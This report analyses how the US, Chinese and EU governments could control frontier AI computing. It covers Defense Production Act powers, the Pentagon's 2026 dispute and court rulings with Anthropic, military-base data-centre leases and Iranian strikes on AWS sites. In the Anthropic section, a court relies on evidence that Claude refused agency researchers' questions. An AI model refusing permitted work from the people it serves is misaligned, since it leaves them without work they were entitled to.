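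Allocation goes further, because officials decide who gets a scarce resource, how much and on what conditions. The government used it to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that presidents have hardly used the power since. To control how a material is distributed among civilian buyers, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the armed forces could not otherwise get enough without serious disruption. Advanced chips could meet that test in a major war.

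The act has never clearly covered products that a company does not already make. Some federal agencies claim that it covers them, but Baker argues that Congress would have said so plainly if it had intended that. Courts have also become more sceptical of officials who claim sweeping powers from vague wording. The Supreme Court used that reasoning to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs.

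For AI, much depends on what the government demands. If it wants an existing model without the contract terms that restrict its use, officials could argue that the product is the same because the weights haven't changed. The developer could answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no version without them. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government.

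An order to retrain the model so that it stops refusing certain requests would be harder to defend, because the result looks much more like a new product. The government's best argument is that the act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology. In 2016 a judge refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone. That judge was applying a weaker law, but other judges might be just as reluctant to force a company to build something it opposes. The company could also argue that training is constitutionally protected speech. Even if the government won, it could not use the priority power to order individual researchers to do the work, because that power excludes employment contracts.

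### Whether the act is in force

Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has often done for short periods. They lapsed in October and November 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone advised that during a lapse agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, though they can arguably place further orders under existing ones. If a crisis began during a lapse, the president would have to wait for Congress to renew the powers.

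The Defense Production Act's expiring powers are almost certainly in force until 11 December 2026, and Congress will have to act again to keep them after that. They were due to expire on 30 September, but a draft section of a stopgap funding bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), would extend them to 11 December. Trump signed the bill on 2 September. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) confirms that it extended many expiring authorities but does not list these powers. On 22 October, Trump used the act to support oil production, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. The act's part on voluntary agreements does not expire.

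A House bill would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031 but limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A committee approved it 41–0 in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), which found no matching Senate bill by August. The limit would restrain a president less than it seems to, because he can declare a national emergency himself.

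### An example: putting a defence customer first

Suppose a cloud company rents out 100,000 AI chips at one site. An AI developer is training a model on 60,000 of them, other customers use 30,000, and 10,000 are idle. The Pentagon places a priority order to rent 30,000 chips for 90 days at the normal price.

1. The company checks whether it has grounds to refuse. It already rents out chips and the Pentagon accepts its usual terms, so it probably has none. It has 15 working days to answer an ordinary priority order, or 10 if the order has the higher DX rating.
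2. It assigns the 10,000 idle chips to the Pentagon and takes the other 20,000 from the developer.
3. The developer complains that the company has broken its contract. The act protects the company from paying damages for delays that result from obeying the order.
4. If the company needs extra equipment, it passes the priority rating on to its American suppliers. The rating does not bind TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

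If the training run had 90 days left and can continue at two-thirds speed, two-thirds of the remaining work will be done after 90 days. The developer then gets its chips back and needs another 30 days to finish, so the order delays the model by a month. The Pentagon gets computing capacity but no right to the developer's weights.

An AI developer that uses all its chips itself could object that it does not rent out chips. The government would then need a special direction from the Commerce Department or the less tested allocation power. A company that wilfully disobeyed a valid order would risk a fine of only $10,000, though its executives could face up to a year in prison.

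### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The government nearly tested the act on a frontier developer in February 2026. The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 under a contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Both restrictions conflicted with the "any lawful use" clause that Hegseth's January strategy required, and Anthropic refused to drop them.

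On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until that Friday to accept. Officials threatened to end Anthropic's contract, use the Defense Production Act or declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps its products out of defence work. Rozenshtein observed that the last two threats were hard to reconcile, because using the Act implied that Claude was essential to defence, while the supply-chain label implied that it was a danger.

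The administration apparently dropped the DPA threat that Friday, according to Lawfare. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out. Hegseth also announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. On 3 March he formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the decisions in separate courts.

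The government's central argument was that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman saying in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. By that account, the restrictions would have limited the Pentagon little in practice, but it objected to a private company having a veto. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that commanders cannot depend on a model if its supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

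Anthropic wanted a binding promise, and Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable to run weapons without human control. In court, the company said that the government was punishing it for its views and could do the same to any contractor. The Pentagon could have bought from a competitor, and the lawsuits were mostly about whether it could go further than switching suppliers.

In late March a judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures before her. The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation. The final rulings also went different ways:

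| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2–1 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under section 3252 was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) also blocked the wider bans and called the record behind the measures "slim", but it left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

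The appeals court ruled on a law with broader wording. It held that a supplier could be a risk without hostile intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic once said a possible operation would break its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to fear a refusal during combat. It also found that Hegseth had acted because contract talks failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

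*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, is sceptical of the ruling. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, so the judges relied partly on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model. Every developer trains its own models, and all of those models sometimes refuse requests. If the reasoning stands, the Pentagon could use this law against almost any developer that disagreed with it about terms.

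On 18 November, the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. Until it does, contractors may have to report their use of Anthropic's products in defence work, and remove them if the Pentagon tells them to.

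Neither law lets the government make Anthropic supply anything. Designation can put pressure on a company by driving away its customers, but if the company still refuses, the armed forces lose a model they wanted. The Pentagon got its terms more easily from other companies. By late February, several competitors had reportedly accepted them for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work as well.

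### Shares, promises and a task force

The government has milder means of influence, such as owning part of a company. The 5 per cent stake that OpenAI reportedly suggested in July would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, according to Techdirt. An ordinary holding of that size would bring dividends and a small share of the votes. It would not let officials see the model weights, control the company's chips or stop a release unless the agreement added those rights. The stake could also weaken oversight, since the government would lose money if it restricted the company's products.

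Trump signed the voluntary White House accord on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, who promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke its promises would face bad publicity and an angry president, which may matter more than usual given what happened to Anthropic.

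On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". A president can create such a body without Congress, but it has only the power over companies that existing law gives it or the president delegates to it, so the announcement did not change what the government can order a developer to do. Clayton's access to intelligence and to the president could still give him influence over companies.

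Two less familiar parts of the DPA would give officials more options. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) propose using the act's survey power every quarter to find out what developers' best models can do, including unreleased ones. In 2023, President Biden used the act's information powers to make developers report on training and safety tests, but that order has since been withdrawn. Frazier and Rozenshtein also suggest voluntary agreements under which developers would all hold back models with certain dangerous abilities. Competitors that made such a deal privately might break antitrust law, but the act gives them a defence if the government arranges the agreement and finds no less anticompetitive way to achieve its purpose. Such an agreement might be the quickest legal route to the shared limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November, though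 any company could decline to join.

### China's more direct powers

The Chinese government has fewer legal obstacles. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian equipment and premises, with compensation. Rules introduced in 2023 require AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", and many of these services need a security assessment before release. The government can therefore routinely demand changes to a model's behaviour, whereas an American order to retrain a model would be legally untested.

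The Communist Party also works inside companies. Chinese company law requires firms to support party organisations among their staff, and executives know that regulators and courts will not side with them against the party leadership. This makes formal orders less necessary and harder for outsiders to trace.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops the Doubao AI models, is a well-documented case. In April 2018 regulators ordered it to close a popular joke-sharing app whose content they considered vulgar. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly the next day and promised to build official values into the company's technology, strengthen party work and increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. In 2021 a firm owned by state bodies bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The US government has a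 far larger stake in Intel but less say there.

Power over an AI company does not guarantee good results, because a government can make a developer use worse hardware more easily than it can improve that hardware. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei chips, but that technical problems during training forced the company to return to Nvidia chips and delayed its next model. The report relied on unnamed sources, but it is consistent with the known weaknesses of Chinese chips.

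### Lawful and practicable control

In the United States, the law gives the government much more power over computing capacity than over the people who develop models:

| Measure | In peace | In a major war | Main practical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting information on models | Lawful | Lawful | Officials need experts to interpret it |
| Priority for services already on sale | Lawful for national defence | Lawful | Other customers lose capacity |
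| Rationing chips and computing time | Possible but barely tested | Courts would probably allow it | Officials must judge who needs what |
| Removing contract restrictions | Disputed | Disputed, with a stronger government case | A willing supplier may be easier to use |
| Forced retraining | Doubtful | Doubtful without a new law | Depends on unwilling engineers |
| Taking over a developer | Needs a new law and compensation | Congress could pass one quickly | Cost, and staff who can resign |

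The judgements about war are forecasts, because no court has ruled on most of these measures for AI. Judges tend to defer to the executive in wartime. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court excused Hegseth's failure to follow the usual procedure partly because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. A larger war would give officials a stronger argument for urgency, and a frightened Congress could grant the authority that Truman lacked when he seized the steel mills. The government would still have a constitutional duty to pay for any property it took, and OpenAI alone was worth $852 billion in March.

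A temporary takeover like that of the railways would cost less than buying a developer, and it would keep data centres running if most of the technicians stayed. It would help less with developing the next model, because researchers could leave. A government that needed a better model within months would probably do better by offering money, chips and security clearances than by issuing an order.

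The government may have more power over models it already runs. The Pentagon kept using the military version of Claude for a time after designating Anthropic a risk. If the government refused to delete an installed copy when a contract ended, the company might find it hard to get the copy back. Under federal law, the owner of a patent or copyright generally cannot stop the government from using it and can only sue for payment. Whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled. An old copy would soon fall behind the newest models, but it could keep a military system working through a war during a legal dispute over payment.

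## Computing that states already own, host or direct

A government has less need of emergency powers if it already owns computing capacity or has reserved some in advance. The American, Chinese and European governments all own some, but most of their systems are small by frontier standards. Private companies would own most of the machines at the largest sites the US government has planned.

### Land in exchange for computing

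On 26 March 2026 the US Army announced that it had conditionally chosen two developers to build large commercial data centres on its bases. Carlyle, an investment firm, would build on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, beside El Paso, Texas. CyrusOne, a data-centre company owned by funds managed by KKR and BlackRock, would build on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. According to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026), the selection gave each company only the exclusive right to negotiate a lease. WTOP News' *Proposed Fort Bliss data center could use more power* (2026) reported that a month later the army still had no definitive agreement with Carlyle.

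The deals rely on a law that lets the armed forces lease out land they aren't using but want to keep. Such leases normally last no more than five years, and the government can end them at any time. The National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026) explains that the army secretary can waive both conditions to promote national defence or the public interest. The army plans 50-year leases at Fort Bliss and Dugway, since few developers would spend billions of dollars on a site they might soon lose.

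The developers would pay for construction, run the sites and eventually clear them away. An army spokesperson quoted in Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* said the army would take its rent in computing capacity instead of cash, and the developers could sell the rest. The army has not said how much it will get. Its spokesperson said "a key portion", and Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers* mentions an unspecified percentage. WTOP News reports that Carlyle would use most of the capacity at Fort Bliss and the military would have a more secure part of the site.

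The army wants the Fort Bliss site to open with about 100 MW of computing by the end of 2027 and grow to use 3,000 MW of electricity by 2029. That is nearly three times the power of Amazon's New Carlisle campus and more than El Paso's electricity company can generate. Bisnow, citing the Financial Times, puts the cost of each project at $2 billion. At Colossus's cost per megawatt, that would cover hardware for only roughly the first 100 MW at Fort Bliss, and nobody has published a budget for the rest. Dugway is due to open in fiscal 2029.

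The army already has smaller data centres. In December 2025 it finished modernising one at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state, and it buys capacity there as a service, according to *U.S. Army completes final data center as-a-service project* (Christ, 2025). But the army secretary, Dan Driscoll, said Fort Bliss would have the Pentagon's first "hyper-scale" data centre, meaning one as large as those big cloud companies build.

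### More bases, with power stations

The air force made a similar offer in October 2025, covering 3,100 acres at five bases, most of it at Edwards Air Force Base in California (Association of Defense Communities, *Air Force Leasing Land for Private Data Centers*, 2025). Developers could build in stages, but each site had to reach 100 MW in a reasonable time, according to Arnold Air Force Base's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. The leases were for commercial developments, though the air force might buy some services from them, as Mesch (2025) reported in *Air Force planning to lease land at bases*.

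These offers and similar ones from other federal agencies had mixed results. The National Law Review suggests that leasing restrictions, environmental reviews and base security put developers off while they could still find private land. Since then, opposition to data centres has grown in many towns, which could make a fenced military site more attractive.

On 19 November 2026 the US Army offered land at nine bases to developers. Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026) lists Fort Bragg, Blue Grass Army Depot, Pine Bluff Arsenal, Fort Rucker, Fort Hood, Fort McCoy, Sierra Army Depot, Tooele Army Depot and Joint Base Lewis-McChord. Each developer must build a power station and may add a data centre, and the army prefers bids that include both. If the public grid fails, the developer must start supplying the base with electricity within an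 hour and continue for at least 14 days.

Developers must provide this backup power as part of their rent, but they don't have to provide computing. The army would most like an isolated data centre built for top-secret work, but it does not promise to buy any capacity, and developers have to find their own customers. The new leases could therefore make the bases better able to survive a power cut without giving the army any computing. Bids are due on 18 January 2027.

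### Objections and replies

In El Paso the main worry is water. The wells at Fort Bliss draw on the same aquifer as the city, and the army rated the area's water risk as "extremely high" in its request for bids. Alex Mayer, a civil engineer at the University of Texas at El Paso, expected higher water bills and air pollution. In KVIA's *'We have to push our leaders'* (2026) he also complained about a lack of transparency and estimated that the land could hold 6,200 homes. The city's representative in Congress, Escobar (2026), wrote to Driscoll in May about the project's scope, location, environmental effects and security. In Utah, the Skull Valley Band of Goshute opposes the Dugway project because it fears losing groundwater, according to KSL's *Goshute Indian tribe voices opposition to U.S. Army data center proposal*.

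Proximity to homes is another concern. *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that one parcel under consideration at Fort Hood was within half a mile of houses and businesses.

The army replied that Fort Bliss would be "water neutral", meaning the project would replace as much water as it used, but did not explain how. According to DefenseScoop's *Army picks companies to build commercial data centers*, it also said that developers would build their own power and water systems and that an environmental review must come before any lease. The November offer is stricter because it bars projects from drawing on aquifers. The army may have learned from El Paso, although the new rule does not apply to Fort Bliss.

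The army has been less accommodating about whether residents want the data centre. Its deputy undersecretary, David Fitzgerald, called the capacity a strategic priority and said "we need to put them somewhere". Some of the nine sites are also under exclusive federal jurisdiction, which may limit what state and local governments can regulate there. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that the administration's efforts to speed up construction have made local fears worse.

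Tyson Slocum of the campaign group Public Citizen told Truthout that the leases could be "a huge public subsidy" if developers got the land cheaply. The army answered that it would receive computing without spending cash, and that the developers would take the financial risk. Both could be right, but nobody outside the negotiations can check the deal without knowing what share of the computing capacity the army would get.

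Members of Congress have also questioned the plans, according to Raw Story's *'It's just not right'* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The House asked for scrutiny of new sites and, over the army's objections, voted to restrict foreign components in them (see "How far military demand drives AI today").

### The Energy Department's machines

The US government's most powerful computers belong to the Energy Department, which designs nuclear weapons and runs 17 national laboratories. In November 2025 Trump ordered the department to start the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. In the order, he compared the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

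The Genesis Mission is much narrower than the government AI project that Aschenbrenner predicts. The Energy Department is to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories into a single system. Researchers would use it to train models for fields such as materials science, and AI agents would suggest experiments and analyse the results. The order gave the department 270 days, until August 2026, to show the system working on at least one problem. It did not merge any companies or provide new money. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which remained free to develop their own models.

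The laboratories' newest AI machines also depend on companies. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced that it would build two systems with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Equinox would have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Solstice would have 100,000. The department also planned two machines at Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery, in a partnership with the chip designer AMD worth about $1 billion. Reuters reported that the companies would supply the capital and the machines, the department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing power.

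A Blackwell chip is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, so Solstice would have the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s. That is close to the capacity of Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents, but less than a fifth of the 1.4 million that Epoch AI expected at the most powerful site in 2026. Equinox would have less than 2 per cent of that 1.4 million.

El Capitan is more capable than these comparisons suggest. It has 22 per cent of the performance that Colossus had in March 2025, equivalent to about 44,000 H100s. By the formula in "Frontier compute and the ways a state can control it", it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 66 days. The largest known runs have been several times bigger, and El Capitan is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons. The government could train a respectable model on it, but would have to stop other important work and would still be behind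 the leading companies.

The Energy Department is also offering land for private AI data centres, in an arrangement that resembles the army's leases. It chose sites at Oak Ridge, in Idaho, at Paducah in Kentucky and at Savannah River in South Carolina. Three of the four once made material for nuclear weapons, so they have guards, spare land and strong connections to the electricity grid.

### China's state computing and private developers

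In 2022 the Chinese government approved the Eastern Data, Western Computing programme. It set up eight national computing hubs, with ten clusters of data centres, and aimed to move work from crowded eastern cities to inland provinces with cheaper electricity. State-owned telecoms companies have built data centres in these hubs, as have private companies such as Huawei, whose site at Horinger is in one of the ten clusters. The state plans where the computing goes and helps provide land and power, but it doesn't necessarily own the machines.

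Local governments also backed many data centres, some of which did not attract enough customers. Reuters reported in July 2025 that such centres were running at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, and that officials wanted a national network to sell the surplus. The surplus would be difficult to combine for a large training run because the chips differ in type and location. A ministry could more easily use it to run existing models.

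The government has more direct control over state-funded sites. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. The rule guarantees a market for Huawei and other Chinese chip designers, much as American military orders did for early microchip makers, but in the short term it leaves state-funded centres with slower chips that are harder to use for training.

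Most of China's strongest models come from private companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. They train on chips they own or rent, some of them outside China. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asia to get access to Nvidia chips, while DeepSeek trained in China. State bodies also train large models. China Telecom, a state-owned company, announced one with a trillion weights in 2024 and said it had used only Chinese chips. There is no reliable figure for how much frontier training takes place in state-owned centres.

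The Chinese state therefore relies on companies for frontier AI almost as much as the American government does. It has more power to direct them, as ByteDance's history shows, but it can't easily use that power over chips in Malaysia. If a war cut China off from foreign data centres, more of the training would move to chips that the state and its companies already had in China.

### Europe's public programme

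The European Union has gone furthest in treating AI computing as a public service. Its supercomputing body, EuroHPC, shares the cost of large machines with national governments and lets researchers and small companies apply for time on them. The most powerful, JUPITER at Jülich in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, roughly an eighth as many as Colossus had that spring. By October 2025 EuroHPC had chosen 19 "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with technical help for companies. The European Commission also wants up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, which would make each about as large as Solstice, and has proposed a €20 billion fund to attract private investors. The EU mainly wants to help European companies and depend less on American cloud providers. Governments could redirect some of the programme's machines in a war,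 but none matches the largest private clusters.

### How much control each arrangement gives

On the scale from customer to owner, most of these projects are in the middle:

| Computing | Status | Who provides or owns the machines | Form of state control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army data centre at Lewis-McChord | In use | Army buys capacity as a service | Customer |
| Fort Bliss and Dugway | Developers chosen conditionally | Developers or their customers | Landlord with reserved capacity |
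| Air force sites and the nine army bases | Land offered | Developers or their customers | Landlord |
| Energy Department land | Sites chosen | Companies | Landlord |
| Lux and Discovery | Announced in 2025 | Companies, under a sharing agreement | Host with reserved capacity |
| El Capitan | In use | US government | Owner |
| Chinese state-funded centres | In use, with more planned | State companies, local governments and partners | Owner, or direction through funding rules |
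| Private Chinese clusters | In use | Companies | Legal direction, weaker abroad |
| JUPITER | In use | Public bodies | Owner |
| European gigafactories | Planned | Public and private partners | Part-owner or reserved capacity |

The Pentagon's AI Arsenal, still unfunded, would add large government-owned sites.

### Whether a data centre on a base is a military one

The leases at Fort Bliss and Dugway do not amount to military computing, although the sites would be inside military boundaries and Driscoll calls AI "a strategic asset for the Army". Carlyle does not train AI models and would probably rent most of the space to cloud companies or AI developers, whose customers could be anywhere.

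The form of rent gives some idea of how small the army's share could be. The services it accepts must be worth at least as much as the rent on the land. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an acre at Fort Bliss would rent for $10,000 a year. The whole site would then rent for

1,384 × $10,000 ≈ $14 million a year.

If computing hardware costs $7 billion for 300 MW, as at Colossus, and lasts five years, each megawatt costs about $4.7 million a year before electricity and staff. The rent would pay for about 3 MW, or 3 per cent of the first stage. The army may negotiate a much larger share, since developers might pay extra for a protected site and quicker permits. Even a small percentage could be valuable if the site reached its full 3,000 MW, since a tenth of that would equal all the power Colossus needed in March 2025.

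In an emergency the army might also want the tenants' computing capacity, but being the landlord would be of limited help. According to Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026), the government may keep ownership of the land, regulatory authority and a right to inspect. Under the November offer, the army must also approve any change of owner, and will generally reject loans that limit its right to end the lease. These conditions let the army keep out a hostile investor, but they don't entitle it to the tenants' chips or the models on them. Ending a lease would also remove the company that knew how to run the site. To claim more capacity, the government would probably need a clause in the lease or a priority order under the Defense Production Act. Such an order would apply equally to a data centre off army land.

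The Stratos project in northern Utah has an even weaker military connection. FOX 13's *Here are the ties between the Stratos data center and the U.S* reports that it would stand on land controlled by a state agency for military development. Taxes from the project would pay for National Guard buildings, including a new armoury. Its backers hope that the armed forces or defence contractors will become customers, but the armed forces would have no claim on the computing.

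The best military argument for using a base is protection. Major General Curtis Taylor, who commands Fort Bliss, said the army has to guard the servers it depends on, and a base already has fences, troops and staff with security clearances. A frontier developer worried about spies might value those too. But if the army's servers share a site with commercial ones, an enemy may not try to tell them apart (see "What war does to data centres and chip supply").

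## What war does to data centres and chip supply

The fences and troops that make an army base attractive to a data-centre company offer little protection against drones. In 2026 Iran attacked American-owned commercial data centres in two Gulf states, and by September Amazon had given up on recovering some of its customers' data. A war around Taiwan would probably harm AI development more, because it could stop the supply of new chips.

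### The strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Early the next day, drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to banks, companies and governments. Soon afterwards, a drone damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. AWS at first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire. On 2 March it blamed drones, as w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* noted. The strikes disrupted about 60 services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, and AWS told customers to restore their data from copies in other regions.

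Amazon and Iran agree about the strikes on Amazon's data centres in the UAE but describe the attack in Bahrain differently. Amazon confirmed two direct hits in the UAE and one strike "in close proximity" to its Bahraini site. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Iran also said it had aimed at the Bahraini site, which could fit Amazon's account if the drone missed.

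A second group of AWS buildings in Bahrain failed in April, taking the company's whole operation there offline. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war, but fighting resumed in July. On 21 July the IRGC said that its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central site in Bahrain. Altawell (2026), in *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, could not verify the claim. Iran called the attack retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power station. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) noted that the site's outage was not evidence of a strike, since the site had been offline for months.

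Two weeks later, CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reported the July attack as fact and cited satellite images of extensive damage. The images make it more likely that the attack happened, but some of the damage may date from the spring. Amazon declined to comment. So far, only Iran has claimed that the missiles destroyed the site.

CNN also reported that the United States had attacked an Iranian data centre in response. This was probably the bank data centre in Tehran that *美伊战事新变化* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, mentions in its summary of CNN's reporting. CNN counted at least five attacked data centres by early August, though it may have counted the Bahraini site twice.

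On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover any data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three groups of buildings in the UAE. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, some using back-ups and others doing without the lost data. AWS is replacing equipment in the UAE and promised news "in the coming months". It will say more about Bahrain in early 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). In October Mohsen Rezaei, a former IRGC commander, warned that Iran could attack data centres across the region if the fighting resumed.

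### Fire, water and nearby back-ups

An attack drone of the kind Iran uses typically carries about 50 kilograms of explosive, too little to flatten a large data centre. Much of the harm came after the strikes, which started fires and led the authorities to cut the power. A sudden power cut stops both the servers and their cooling, and can corrupt data that a machine is writing. Smoke leaves corrosive soot on circuits far from the flames. Water from the firefighting caused more damage, according to an AWS statement quoted in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Even where the servers survive, the owner may wait months for new transformers and switchgear.

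AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", groups of one or more data centres with their own power and cooling. The zones are within about 100 kilometres of each other so that a bank, for example, can record a payment in two of them almost at once. A signal in optical fibre takes about a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres and back. Over several thousand kilometres it takes tens of milliseconds, which would slow every transaction.

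Separate zones protect against accidents. If each had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of losing all three would be

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in a million.

In a war, several zones can fail together because one enemy can target them all. Iran sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles toward the UAE, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. AWS said the damage in Bahrain affected several zones and was more than its systems were designed to withstand. A copy of the data in another country would have survived, but the UAE generally restricts sending data abroad. It relaxed those rules for some organisations only after the attacks.

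The damaged buildings were ordinary cloud centres, and there is no public evidence that the attacks interrupted the training of a frontier model. A training cluster is much larger, so it would be easier to find, and it would also be harder to divide between sites. Iran was retaliating for attacks on its territory, so the strikes are weak evidence for the theory that states will sabotage a rival's AI project to stop it succeeding.

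### Building within range of Iran

The largest AI site at risk is a data-centre campus still under construction in Abu Dhabi. Presidents Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed unveiled the plan for the 5-gigawatt campus, the largest outside the United States, in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, leads the project. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing about $30 billion, with OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia among the partners. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of the site. People familiar with the project confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

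Reuters' sources said in September that the UAE would probably replace the single campus with a network of sites around the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. The redesign also included interceptors and jamming equipment to defend against drones and missiles. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned and that it reviewed the details continuously.

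Dispersing data centres means that every extra site needs its own grid connection, back-up generators and cooling, and splitting a cluster can slow training, according to The National's opinion column *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (late October 2026). The compromise seems to be to finish the first phase with some added protection and disperse the rest. An executive at a state AI company told El Colombiano, in *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?*, that work on Stargate UAE "never stopped" and that the first 200 megawatts were almost ready, but The National's columnist could not tell how far the work had got. The builders will also need to keep buying chips, and the UAE can get advanced American ones without individual licences only until about April 2027.

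OpenAI was supposed to be the first tenant and eventually take a fifth of the 5 gigawatts. By September it had not signed a lease, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. The war may not be the only reason, but OpenAI was still willing to make large commitments elsewhere, and in August it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). It has not abandoned Abu Dhabi either. On 2 November it signed four agreements there on government services, investment and energy, among other things, including a five-year deal to bring its models to Emirati businesses and schools (The Next Web, 2026, *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments*). Selling software in the Emirates exposes much less of OpenAI's money to Iranian drone attacks than renting a gigawatt of computing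 capacity there would.

Insurance has become harder to get. A broker at Marsh told CNN that some clients were hesitating over projects and that some insurers wouldn't accept certain risks. War cover could also be expensive. The Wall Street Journal puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity at $50 billion or more. If insurers charged a hypothetical 1 per cent of that a year, the premium would be at least $500 million. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would cost about $440 million at $50 each. Cheap electricity is one of the Gulf's main attractions, but the premium would exceed the entire electricity bill.

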